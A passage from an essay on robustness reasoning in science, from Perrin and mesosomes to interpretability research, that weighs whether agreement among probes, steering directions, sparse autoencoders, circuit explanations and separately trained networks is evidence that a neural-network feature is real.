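independent estimates. For example, 162 estimates with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 5. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 they count as about 62. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.2 that limit is 5, so adding more estimates to the 162 would achieve almost nothing. These figures are also only illustrations, although researchers have measured how strongly the errors of different language models are correlated.

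Both formulas require the probability of a shared error, which nobody knew for mesosomes. Before Nanninga's experiments, a biologist could have suspected that fixation was distorting the cells, but could hardly have said whether the chance was 1% or 30%. The formulas show that looking for a shared error may be more useful than adding another method, but finding one takes a different kind of reasoning.

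### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach doubts that scientists look for probabilistic independence at all. When Robert Brown saw a plant's pollen grains moving in water, he suspected that the movement was specific to that plant. He tried pollen from other plants, then other materials, then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The grains moved every time, and Perrin later cited these experiments as evidence that the cause lies inside the liquid.

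The pollen experiments are a standard example of a result that scientists trusted because it survived so many changes, but they were far from independent. If some living force in pollen caused the movement, rather than molecules, then seeing one kind of pollen move would make it much more likely that the next kind would move too. The results are therefore connected if the molecular hypothesis is false, which violates the condition for multiplying their likelihood ratios.

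On Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful variety when it can distinguish the favoured hypothesis from a rival that also explains the earlier results. The new method should be very likely to give the same result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and very unlikely to if the rival is true. In experiments on Brownian motion, powdered stone met this requirement because molecules would move it and a living force would not. The rest of the experiment could stay the same.

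Ruling out a rival explanation supports the favoured hypothesis more when the rival was more plausible. Suppose that after watching pollen move, someone gives molecules a probability of 0.2, a living force 0.5, and all other explanations together 0.3. They then see powdered stone move too, which rules out the living force. If the stone's motion was as likely under the other explanations as under molecules, the probability of molecules rises to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If it was half as likely, the probability rises to about 0.57. But if the living force had started at 0.02 and the other explanations at 0.78, with the motion equally likely under them and under molecules, ruling out the living force would have raised the probability of molecules only to about 0.204.

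A rival hypothesis can compete with the favoured one even when both could be true. Molecules and a living force could both be moving the pollen, for example, but either would be enough to explain the movement, so accepting one removes the reason for believing in the other.

This account fits the mesosome case well. Mesosomes might have been real structures, or fixation might have created them. Biologists could test this by freezing cells without fixing them, but not by looking at fixed cells under a second kind of microscope, since both explanations predicted that the structures would appear there. Culp, whom Schupbach cites, counts the episode in favour of robustness because mesosomes failed to appear when biologists prepared the cells differently. Hudson has argued instead that biologists trusted the better method, not the agreement of several. Nanninga's result can support either reading,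 but his comparison was convincing because he made mesosomes appear and disappear by changing one step.

The account only works for rival explanations that someone has already thought of. If nobody had suspected fixation, nobody would have had a reason to value Nanninga's experiment over another image of fixed cells. In the calculation above, unknown rivals are part of the 0.3 for other explanations, and a test designed to eliminate the living force may not rule them out.

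### When the witnesses are models

Agreement among models raises a further difficulty. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. With no reason to suspect a shared fault, it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. If the person does weigh 300 pounds, that weight causes every reading, so the agreement is no coincidence. But a disease cannot cause several mathematical models of an epidemic to agree in this way.

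Schupbach intended his account to cover models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for some experiments but finds a gap when scientists apply it to models. If two models predict that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease, the hypothesis that it will do so cannot by itself explain their predictions. An explanation also has to include the claim that both models are adequate for answering this question, and not just by luck.

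That addition causes trouble when the models contradict each other. Two climate models may represent clouds with incompatible equations and still agree that the planet will warm by more than a certain amount. If a scientist thinks at most one set of equations can be adequate, then "both models are adequate" is false and can't explain the agreement. If the scientist instead thinks the difference between the equations has no effect on this question, then the second model was bound to agree with the first, so running it could not have ruled anything out.

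Many scientists don't know whether the difference matters. Harris argues that they are merely unsure which of these two positions they are in, and that Schupbach's account fails in both. This step is less convincing, because a scientist who is unsure gives some probability to both models being adequate and some to the first result depending on the first model's cloud equations. A different answer from the second model would have favoured dependence on those equations, so the same answer should count against it.

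Harris allows that agreement among models can still have value. In another of her examples, a detective questions people in a room, knowing that exactly one of them saw a murder and that the others can only guess or lie. If they all name the same suspect, their agreement can't come from all of them having seen the crime, but it is still strong evidence because the witness, whoever it is, has named that suspect.

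Suppose there are four people in the room, exactly one of whom saw the murder, and five equally likely suspects. Those who didn't see it each pick a suspect at random. The probability that the first suspect is guilty starts at 0.2. It rises to 0.4 when one person names that suspect, then to 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1 as the other three agree. The detective can then be certain who is guilty without explaining why the guessers happened to be right.

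The result depends on knowing that there is a witness in the room. Otherwise, even unanimous answers don't make the conclusion certain. And if everyone had agreed in advance to give the same answer, questioning a second person would add no evidence. Harris points out that scientists who want to reason this way about models need some idea of which models could be adequate and how well their collection covers them, since even a large collection may consist of many versions of one bad idea.

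A reply to her earlier paper, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, separates the goal of slightly increasing confidence in a result from the goal of high confidence. If changing one false assumption in a model gives the same result, the result did not need that assumption. This justifies a small increase in confidence, even if the models have much else in common. High confidence requires every assumption in the whole family of models to be either true or shown not to matter.

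### Controlling particular errors

Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, defend independence for the narrower purpose of "triangulation", which means detecting or measuring one thing by several methods to check that it isn't an artefact of any of them. They see this as reasoning about causes, in which something in the world leaves traces in several kinds of data and each method can go wrong in its own characteristic ways. On this view, methods are independent to the extent that their errors have different causes.

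They reply to Schupbach that changing the pollen controlled only for errors due to the type of grain. They accept that this helps locate a problem, but say that triangulation aims to change as much of the causal process as possible, so that it also protects against errors nobody has thought of. Perrin's full set of determinations is a better example of this. When methods share no errors, their agreement rules out every explanation based on a shared error at once. Researchers can use both strategies, and the mesosome episode shows why they might need to. Fitz-James varied a great deal but missed the step that mattered, which Nanninga changed.

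Kuorikoski and Marchionni require only that methods not share errors that could plausibly be mistaken for the thing under study. The results need not be independent under every imaginable alternative. For example, any two experiments would fail in a room without oxygen, because nobody could run them, but nobody considers a lack of oxygen a likely source of false results. On this view, independence comes in degrees, and agreement provides more support when the methods are more independent.

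Researchers can often learn about these errors by experiment, without a complete theory of how their instruments work. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly through the oxygen in the blood. Many scientists distrusted it for years because they did not fully understand the physics behind the signal. Kuorikoski and Marchionni report that these scientists were finally persuaded by an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and found a reliable connection between the stimulation and the fMRI images.

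This answers one of Stegenga's earlier worries, that scientists have no general rule for identifying the doubtful assumptions behind their methods. They may not need one if they can produce a known signal and see how each method responds. The approach works best where researchers can control the thing they are trying to detect. They couldn't do this with mesosomes, because nobody could insert a real one into a bacterium to see what it would look like after fixation.

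The same approach explains when repeating one method is enough. To find the average height of a population, a researcher should measure more people chosen at random. If the measurements are unbiased, each new person adds information, and switching to a worse method for variety would make the estimate worse.

Agreement between two methods mainly supports their result if scientists already have good reason to trust the methods, but it mainly supports the methods if scientists are surer of the result. Kuorikoski and Marchionni warn against counting the same agreement twice, by using it to show that the methods are reliable and then citing that reliability as further evidence for the result.

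Stegenga objects that scientists seldom have a principled way to weigh conflicting evidence from very different sources. Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree that scientists should suspend judgement in such cases. But they add that someone who can't weigh the evidence at all has no basis for saying that agreement strengthens it either.

Two methods can be independent for one claim and dependent for another. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the tiny electric currents that brain cells produce when they communicate, so its physical basis is quite different from that of fMRI. If both show activity in the same area, that is good evidence that the area was active. It is much weaker evidence that the area handles, say, recognizing faces, because with either method that conclusion depends on the same hypotheses about which parts of the brain do what. Similarly, two ways of examining a neural network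 could provide independent evidence that a pattern of activations exists but rely on the same assumption about what it represents.

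## Three ways to apply the argument to networks

When two microscopes show the same body in a blood platelet, the microscopes are the instruments and the body is what they detect. The roles are less clear when researchers report that neural networks agree, because a network can be either the specimen they examine or an instrument that detects something about the world. These roles lead to different arguments, and evidence for one argument may not support another.

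### Instruments and entities

| Argument | Instrument | Entity | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods, one network | Different interpretability methods | A feature in that network | Two kinds of microscope show the same body in a platelet |
| One method, many networks | One interpretability method | A kind of feature that recurs | One microscope shows the same structure in many cells |
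| Networks as instruments | The networks themselves | Something in the world | Thirteen determinations give similar values for Avogadro's number |

Only the argument from several methods closely matches Wimsatt's idea of detecting one thing in several ways. For example, photographs, drawings and weights may all indicate that the same neuron in InceptionV1 detects curves, and each could have misled researchers for a different reason.

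Examining many networks with one method is replication across specimens. It shows how common a kind of feature is and keeps researchers from generalising from one odd network. But it can't reveal a fault in the method, because the fault would affect every network alike. For example, studying several species of bacteria did not expose the mistake about mesosomes.

According to Olah and colleagues, researchers seeking a convincing replication would first characterise several features carefully. They would then show that these features, not merely correlated ones, form in many networks, and that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

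"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" by Huh and colleagues treats the networks as instruments that measure the world through their training data. This argument requires the networks to be independent, and networks trained on the same data may not be.

Finding the same feature in many models doesn't by itself show that the thing it represents exists. Any capable language model presumably represents unicorns in some way, so a feature for unicorns might appear in all of them. That would be good evidence that people write about unicorns, but no evidence that unicorns exist.

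Both arguments about many networks depend on the argument about a single network. Before researchers can report that two networks have the same feature, they have to find it in each, and a method that creates artefacts would also create false agreement between them.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good test case because many kinds of evidence concern the same few neurons. The table lists Olah and colleagues' seven arguments in their original order, along with one way each could mislead.

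| Argument | What it relies on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images generated to excite the neuron | Extreme images may not represent its ordinary behaviour |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite the neuron | Curves may only accompany what it detects |
| Synthetic examples | Drawings of curves | Researchers test only the shapes they think of |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs | Curves may only accompany what it detects |
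| Feature implementation | Incoming weights and labels for earlier neurons | The labels may be wrong |
| Feature use | Outgoing weights and labels for later neurons | The labels may be wrong |
| Handwritten circuit | A replacement with weights set by hand | Different circuits can respond alike |

Dataset examples and joint tuning could easily be wrong in the same way, because joint tuning starts with the same photographs and rotates them. Many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons show clocks. A neuron that responded to only a few curved objects, each in a particular position, might pass both tests.

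The synthetic drawings address this possibility. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, a philosophical study of this research, explain that the drawings ruled out the rival hypothesis that the neurons detect specific objects. The neurons responded to a plain arc, which is not a clock, whatever its colour and whether or not the shape was solid. This is the kind of variety Schupbach values, because the drawings could separate the two hypotheses when the photographs could not. The drawings also provide something like Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity, because straight lines and sharp corners did not excite the neurons strongly.

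The arguments from the weights partly depend on the images. Researchers can read a curve-detecting procedure from a neuron's incoming weights only if they already know that the earlier neurons detect lines and simpler curves. Kästner and Crook report that the team used feature visualisation to help sort the neurons of the first five layers into families. A systematic fault in those visualisations would therefore also undermine the arguments about implementation and use. Kästner and Crook add that visualisation leaves researchers many choices, so relying on it too heavily makes confirmation bias more likely.

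The handwritten circuit is less exposed to this problem. If the researchers had misunderstood the earlier neurons, weights based on that understanding would probably not have reproduced the original responses. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test in Mayo's sense. However, the test compares the two circuits only on the images that researchers tried, and similar responses do not prove that both circuits work the same way.

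All seven arguments also rely on people's judgement of what counts as a curve. As a check, one member of the team later sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a neuron had responded to them. The neuron responded most strongly to clear curves. Weak responses were far more common, and many were to images the sorter had not labelled as curves, although some of these turned out to contain faint curves. By one measure, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation.

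The same seven techniques also support the existence of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond when an image has fine detail on one side and little on the other. Nobody had predicted these neurons, and they confused the team at first, so it is less likely that the researchers saw only what they expected. The neurons probably help the network detect the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

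Olah and colleagues drew the fairly modest conclusion that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that anything else that makes them fire is either rare or has a weaker effect. The evidence supports this well, although the seven arguments overlap and amount to perhaps three or four independent checks. None of them involves switching the neurons off and measuring the effect on the network's answers, so they are better evidence of what the neurons respond to than of what the network does with them.

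### Whether different methods find the same direction

For curve detectors, researchers chose the neuron in advance, so all seven arguments were about the same neuron. When features are directions, each method produces its own direction, so researchers have to check whether the directions match. They can compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

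One common method is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has some property. A linear probe does this by weighting the activations, and its weights form a direction. Another method finds a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for inputs with the property and for inputs without it. Researchers can then test either direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations and observing how the output changes.

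Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these methods in three language models from different families. They constructed a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among inputs of the same class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to telling the classes apart, while a very large one gives the mean difference. The researchers compared steering effects at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

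The best probes gave a random text with the property a higher score than one without it 96–98% of the time. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers, but for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference.

The mean difference and the best probe can point in different directions even if the feature is real. Suppose a network has two neurons. The first neuron's activation is the brightness of a picture, plus 1 if the picture contains a dog, and the second neuron's activation is the brightness alone. The mean difference between pictures with and without dogs is (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the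 mean difference. Adding the mean difference makes the activations look as though a dog were present. Adding the probe direction also lowers the second activation, as though the picture had become darker.

So a low cosine between a probe and a steering direction doesn't show that either is an artefact. Perrin used equations to convert different kinds of measurement into one number, and a similar conversion exists here. Multiplying the ideal linear probe by the overall covariance of the activations gives the mean difference, up to a scale factor. But this is true algebraically for any two groups of inputs with different average activations, however arbitrary the groups. The two methods would have to agree after the conversion, so their agreement would not be evidence of a feature.

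In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used more varied methods on Gemma 2-2B, a small language model. They asked it questions about fifty invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and fifty real ones. Six detectors could tell the two sets apart. A probe and a single attention head (a component that passes information between words) did so perfectly. One neuron was right 88% of the time, and one sparse autoencoder feature responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. The other two used the model's uncertainty about its next word and the length of the vector that represents the name before any layer processes it.

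That is impressive agreement that the model's activations contain the distinction between invented and real names, but it isn't agreement on a direction. The researchers constructed two directions that each separated the two kinds of name almost perfectly, and the cosine between them was only 0.11. Their cosines with a direction that makes the model refuse to answer were 0.12 and −0.06. Unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have cosines of about ±0.02, so some of these values are above chance, but all are far from 1.

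The six detectors also used the same hundred questions, so they could share an error. The length of the name's initial vector alone gave 83% accuracy, so the detectors may have been responding partly to how unusual the name looked. Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head could also distinguish obscure real things from familiar ones. But obscure names are also rarer in text, so this doesn't fully rule out a response to rarity.

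Interventions gave a different result from detection. Amplifying the autoencoder feature up to fifty times did not make the model refuse more often, and pushing along the mean difference made it invent more answers. Detection and intervention agreed better for output format, where one direction both detected and controlled whether the model enclosed its answer in formatting marks. But the researchers had built that direction from the model's output weights, and a second one built from its activations was nearly perpendicular to it.

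In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles. They gave it only three million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) so that they could search it thoroughly. Probes predicted increasingly well whether an attempt would succeed. The researchers also computed mean differences and used an algorithm to search for directions that made correct answers more likely. Outside the attention heads, the directions from the three methods were hardly more alike than random ones, and none consistently improved the model's reasoning.

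A failed intervention can't by itself show that a feature is missing. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) studied 50 concepts in four language models and found that a direction's effect depends on the context. For the direction to promote its concept, the later layers must be sensitive to movement along it, words expressing the concept must already be plausible, and the movement must favour those words over others. Low sensitivity reduced the effect by 84%, and implausible words reduced it by 95%. A direction that was badly aligned with the context could suppress the concept.

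Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output. Steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Many different directions can therefore detect a concept about equally well, so a direction's success at detection does little to distinguish it from the others. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) cites a similar result from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that included sparse autoencoders, where success at detection did not reliably predict success at steering.

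The choice of method also affects what researchers find when they compare networks. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from one model to another using a mapping learned from neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. Mean differences did worse than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Still, two networks may seem to share more of a feature when researchers read it than when they try to change it.

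### What repeating a sparse autoencoder shows

Researchers can change the random seed of a network or of the method they use to examine it. Li and colleagues examined four image classifiers trained from different seeds. Other researchers keep the network fixed and change the seed of the sparse autoencoder they use to examine it, which is like preparing another slide from the same tissue by the same procedure.

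Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many of the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed. On the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported far more overlap in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average.

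| Study | Network | Features in each autoencoder | What had to match | Average share that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder directions | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | About 33,000 | Encoder and decoder directions | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder directions | About 75% |

Part of the difference probably comes from their matching rules. Each feature has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine of at least 0.7 for both directions, and both directions had to pair the feature with the same counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues required 0.7 for the decoder direction only. They also let several features match the same counterpart, but both teams found that this made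 very little difference.

Paulo and Belrose also found that a smaller share of features reappeared when autoencoders for the same network had more features. Longer training increased the overlap, and allowing more features to be active at once reduced it. The two studies also examined different networks and different places within them, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

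Some features reappear much more reliably than others, which an average doesn't show. If every feature in the Pythia autoencoders had a 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight further runs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% were missing from all eight. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split on GPT-2, where many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

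Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction and substituted the result for GPT-2's own activations. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

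These results may not be two independent signs that stable features are real, because a direction's importance for reconstruction could explain both. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so in nearly every run, training strongly favors including a direction that accounts for much of the activations. Removing such a direction will also do the most damage. Both results could therefore appear even if the network itself doesn't use that direction as a unit.

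Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, or subspace, in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often represent this subspace with different sets of directions.

In three dimensions, for example, two runs can span the same space and still appear to disagree completely. One run might use the ordinary axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so with a threshold of 0.7, the two runs would have no features in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the correct subspace but not the individual features the researchers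 had put into it.

Even a feature that appears in all 96 runs has passed only one kind of test, because every run used the same activations and training objective. If that objective favours a "red triangle" feature over separate features for red and triangle, it can do so in every run. Recurrence is therefore evidence only of what Campbell and Fiske call reliability.

Disagreement between runs is more informative. If changing only the seed changes the list of features, the list can't be a complete and unique account of what the network contains. Paulo and Belrose also found that many features missing from other runs were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature will recur. They favour an instrumentalist view of the list. A realist could reply that the runs have detected the subspace, and that the individual directions within it are partly a matter of choice.

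### Several explanations of the same network

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to explain how features work together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check a very large number of explanations. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

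Researchers first looked for circuits that could perform the task with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way consistent with its activations. The circuits allowed 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the network. One computes "A or B, but not both". The other checks "A without B" and "B without A" separately and accepts either. To test a proposed location, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Between them, the two algorithms passed this test perfectly in 159 arrangements.

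Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour, simplify it in the same way, and propose different algorithms or different locations. This definition is somewhat too broad, because a network could contain the same algorithm twice, and explanations that place it in different neurons might then both be true. But different locations can't account for the whole result, since the network passed the causal test for two different algorithms.

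As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical tasks at once, up to about four, reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models perform far more tasks, so the problem of multiple interpretations might be milder in them. The researchers think anyone who expects it to disappear needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

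Thousands of explanations may pass the same test, which is a difficulty for the argument from agreement. The test is then good evidence that one of them is right, but it doesn't show which one. If 45,000 explanations passed one test, a very different test that eliminated 99% of them would leave 450, while a slight variation of the first test might eliminate almost none.

### Proposals for stricter tests

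Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes that researchers accept a mechanism only if it passes three tests. Disabling the circuit must weaken the behaviour (necessity). Copying its activations from another input must transfer the behaviour (sufficiency). Both effects must persist when the input changes in ways that preserve its meaning, such as translation into another language (invariance).

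Suppose a circuit seems to control whether a translation into French uses gender-inclusive wording. Researchers would test it on equivalent sentences in English, German and Spanish. If it worked only for English, it might be responding to the language rather than the meaning. Long would also change cues that should have little effect, such as language or script, and would set the passing score by running the tests on random circuits. The December 2025 paper proposes the experiments but reports no results.

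The proposal is called triangulation, but Kuorikoski and Marchionni use that word differently. Disabling a circuit and copying its activations both intervene on activations, so the two methods can share faults. Changing the language varies the material being tested, much as Perrin varied the resin. This mainly helps rule out one plausible rival explanation, that the circuit responds to the surface form of the text.

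It also might not solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found. In the simplest case, Long's score reduces to the measure they used when they copied activations between runs, and 159 arrangements scored perfectly on that measure. The additional tests would probably eliminate some explanations, but the rule doesn't guarantee that only one would remain.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online framework for grading claims about mechanisms, sets a standard closer to Wimsatt's. To count as triangulated, a claim needs support from methods that fail for different reasons. Researchers must state each method's assumptions, and the claim no longer counts as triangulated if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. Running one method with different settings counts as replication rather than triangulation. Using two versions of activation copying is also more or less replication,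 because both rely on the same assumptions about how interventions work.

The framework also requires a measure of how much the methods agree, such as the number of components that both select divided by the number that at least one selects. If two methods each picked 25 attention heads and had 21 in common, the overlap would be 21/29, or 0.72. The components that every method picks form a "robust core", and claims about this core are better supported than claims about the other components.

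Mechanistic Validity describes induction heads as the strongest candidate for this status. These are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. The evidence comes from where the heads direct their attention, how their weights combine, when they form during training and what happens when researchers disable them. These methods differ from one another much more than two autoencoders trained from different random seeds do. Researchers have also found induction heads in other models, but that is replication across specimens rather than agreement among methods.

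## How far separately trained networks agree

Researchers have found curve detectors and induction heads in many networks, but most of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing whole representations to see whether two networks arrange many inputs in the same way. Nearly everyone who has measured this finds more agreement than chance would produce. In 2026 several groups disagreed about how detailed the agreement is, largely because they measured it differently.

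### Comparing networks with different coordinates

Suppose the twelfth neuron in one network has an activation of 3.1 for a photograph of a dog, and the twelfth neuron in another has an activation of 0.4. The difference means nothing, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. Layers also differ in width, so one network may represent the photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096.

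Swapping neurons is the simplest of these harmless changes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix doesn't affect the output if the next layer's weights compensate. But they prove that a similarity measure that ignores all such changes can't tell representations apart once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs to compare. They recommend ignoring only rotations, reflections, reordering of neurons and uniform changes of scale, none of which alters the relative distances between inputs.

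Researchers can compare networks without matching up their neurons. They can make a table for each network showing how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, and then compare the tables.

### Two measures applied to five inputs

One common measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the $k$ inputs closest to it in each network, calculate the share of these $k$ that appear in both lists, and average that share over all inputs. In the invented example below, each network represents an input by a single number, and $k$ is 1.

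| Input | Position in network A | Nearest in A | Position in network B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | Dog | 3 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | Wolf | 1 | Cat | No |
| Cat | 3 | Dog | 0 | Dog | Yes |
| Car | 10 | Bus | 10 | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | 11 | Car | 11 | Car | Yes |

Four of the five neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.8. If network B's neighbours were random, the expected overlap would be 0.25, because each input has four possible neighbours.

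The other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the whole table of similarities. Researchers first subtract the average activation from every input. They then compute the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table $K$ for one network and $L$ for the other, and combine the tables as follows:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

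CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. When each input has only one number, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.84 here.

If the cat in network B moves from 0 to −30, the dog's nearest neighbour in B becomes the wolf, as in A, so all five nearest neighbours match and the overlap rises to 1. But CKA falls to 0.21, because the cat is now extremely far from everything else in B but not in A. The two measures disagree because neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, while CKA depends on all the distances, especially the large ones.

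A test with a known answer gives some reason to trust CKA. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different seeds, and CKA could match the layers of one network to the corresponding layers of another, which earlier measures could not do.

### Ten neighbours among 1,024 captioned images

In a 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models.

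The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 came from noise or major differences.

They had tried CKA first and seen only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They thought CKA was too strict, since the exact similarity a network assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is sensible, but they gave this reason after CKA had produced a weak result. It would be more convincing if their theory had called for a less strict measure from the start.

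In fact the theory calls for something stronger. It describes an idealised world in which pictures and sentences both record events without losing any information. A network learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together. The best possible network of this kind satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often the underlying events occur together, so it is the same for pictures and for sentences. The two networks' tables would then differ by a constant at most, and their CKA would be 1. Real captions leave out a great deal, and the researchers did find that more detailed captions raised the agreement. Still, the theory predicts that whole tables should match, and the evidence was a modest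 overlap among nearest neighbours.

Stitching experiments provide a different kind of evidence. Researchers joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a linear map, and the combined network still performed well, so the later layers could evidently use what the earlier ones produced. However, a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so successful stitching doesn't show that the two networks place inputs at the same distances from one another.

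### How much agreement chance produces

Two networks with nothing in common would still score above zero for agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why this chance agreement tends to grow with network size.

One reason is that a very wide layer has room to put every input nearly at right angles to every other. Its similarity table then has large numbers where each input is paired with itself and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the networks organise the inputs quite differently. For unrelated networks with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is of order $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$, or about 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. For purely random activations of any width, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which reaches 0.5 when $d$ equals $n$. In the comparisons between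 vision and language models, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8.

The neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on how wide the layers are. A neighbour chosen at random from the other $n-1$ inputs has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being on the second network's list of $k$ neighbours. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

The other reason is depth. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the best of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 50. Anyone who reports only the best pair will therefore find more agreement between deeper networks, even if none of it is real.

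To correct for both effects, the researchers measured how well the same networks agree when nothing connects their inputs:

1. Leave one network's representations alone and shuffle the other's, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Score all the pairs of layers again and keep the best, as in the original analysis.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
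4. Convert the real score $s$ into a corrected one, counting anything below the threshold as zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

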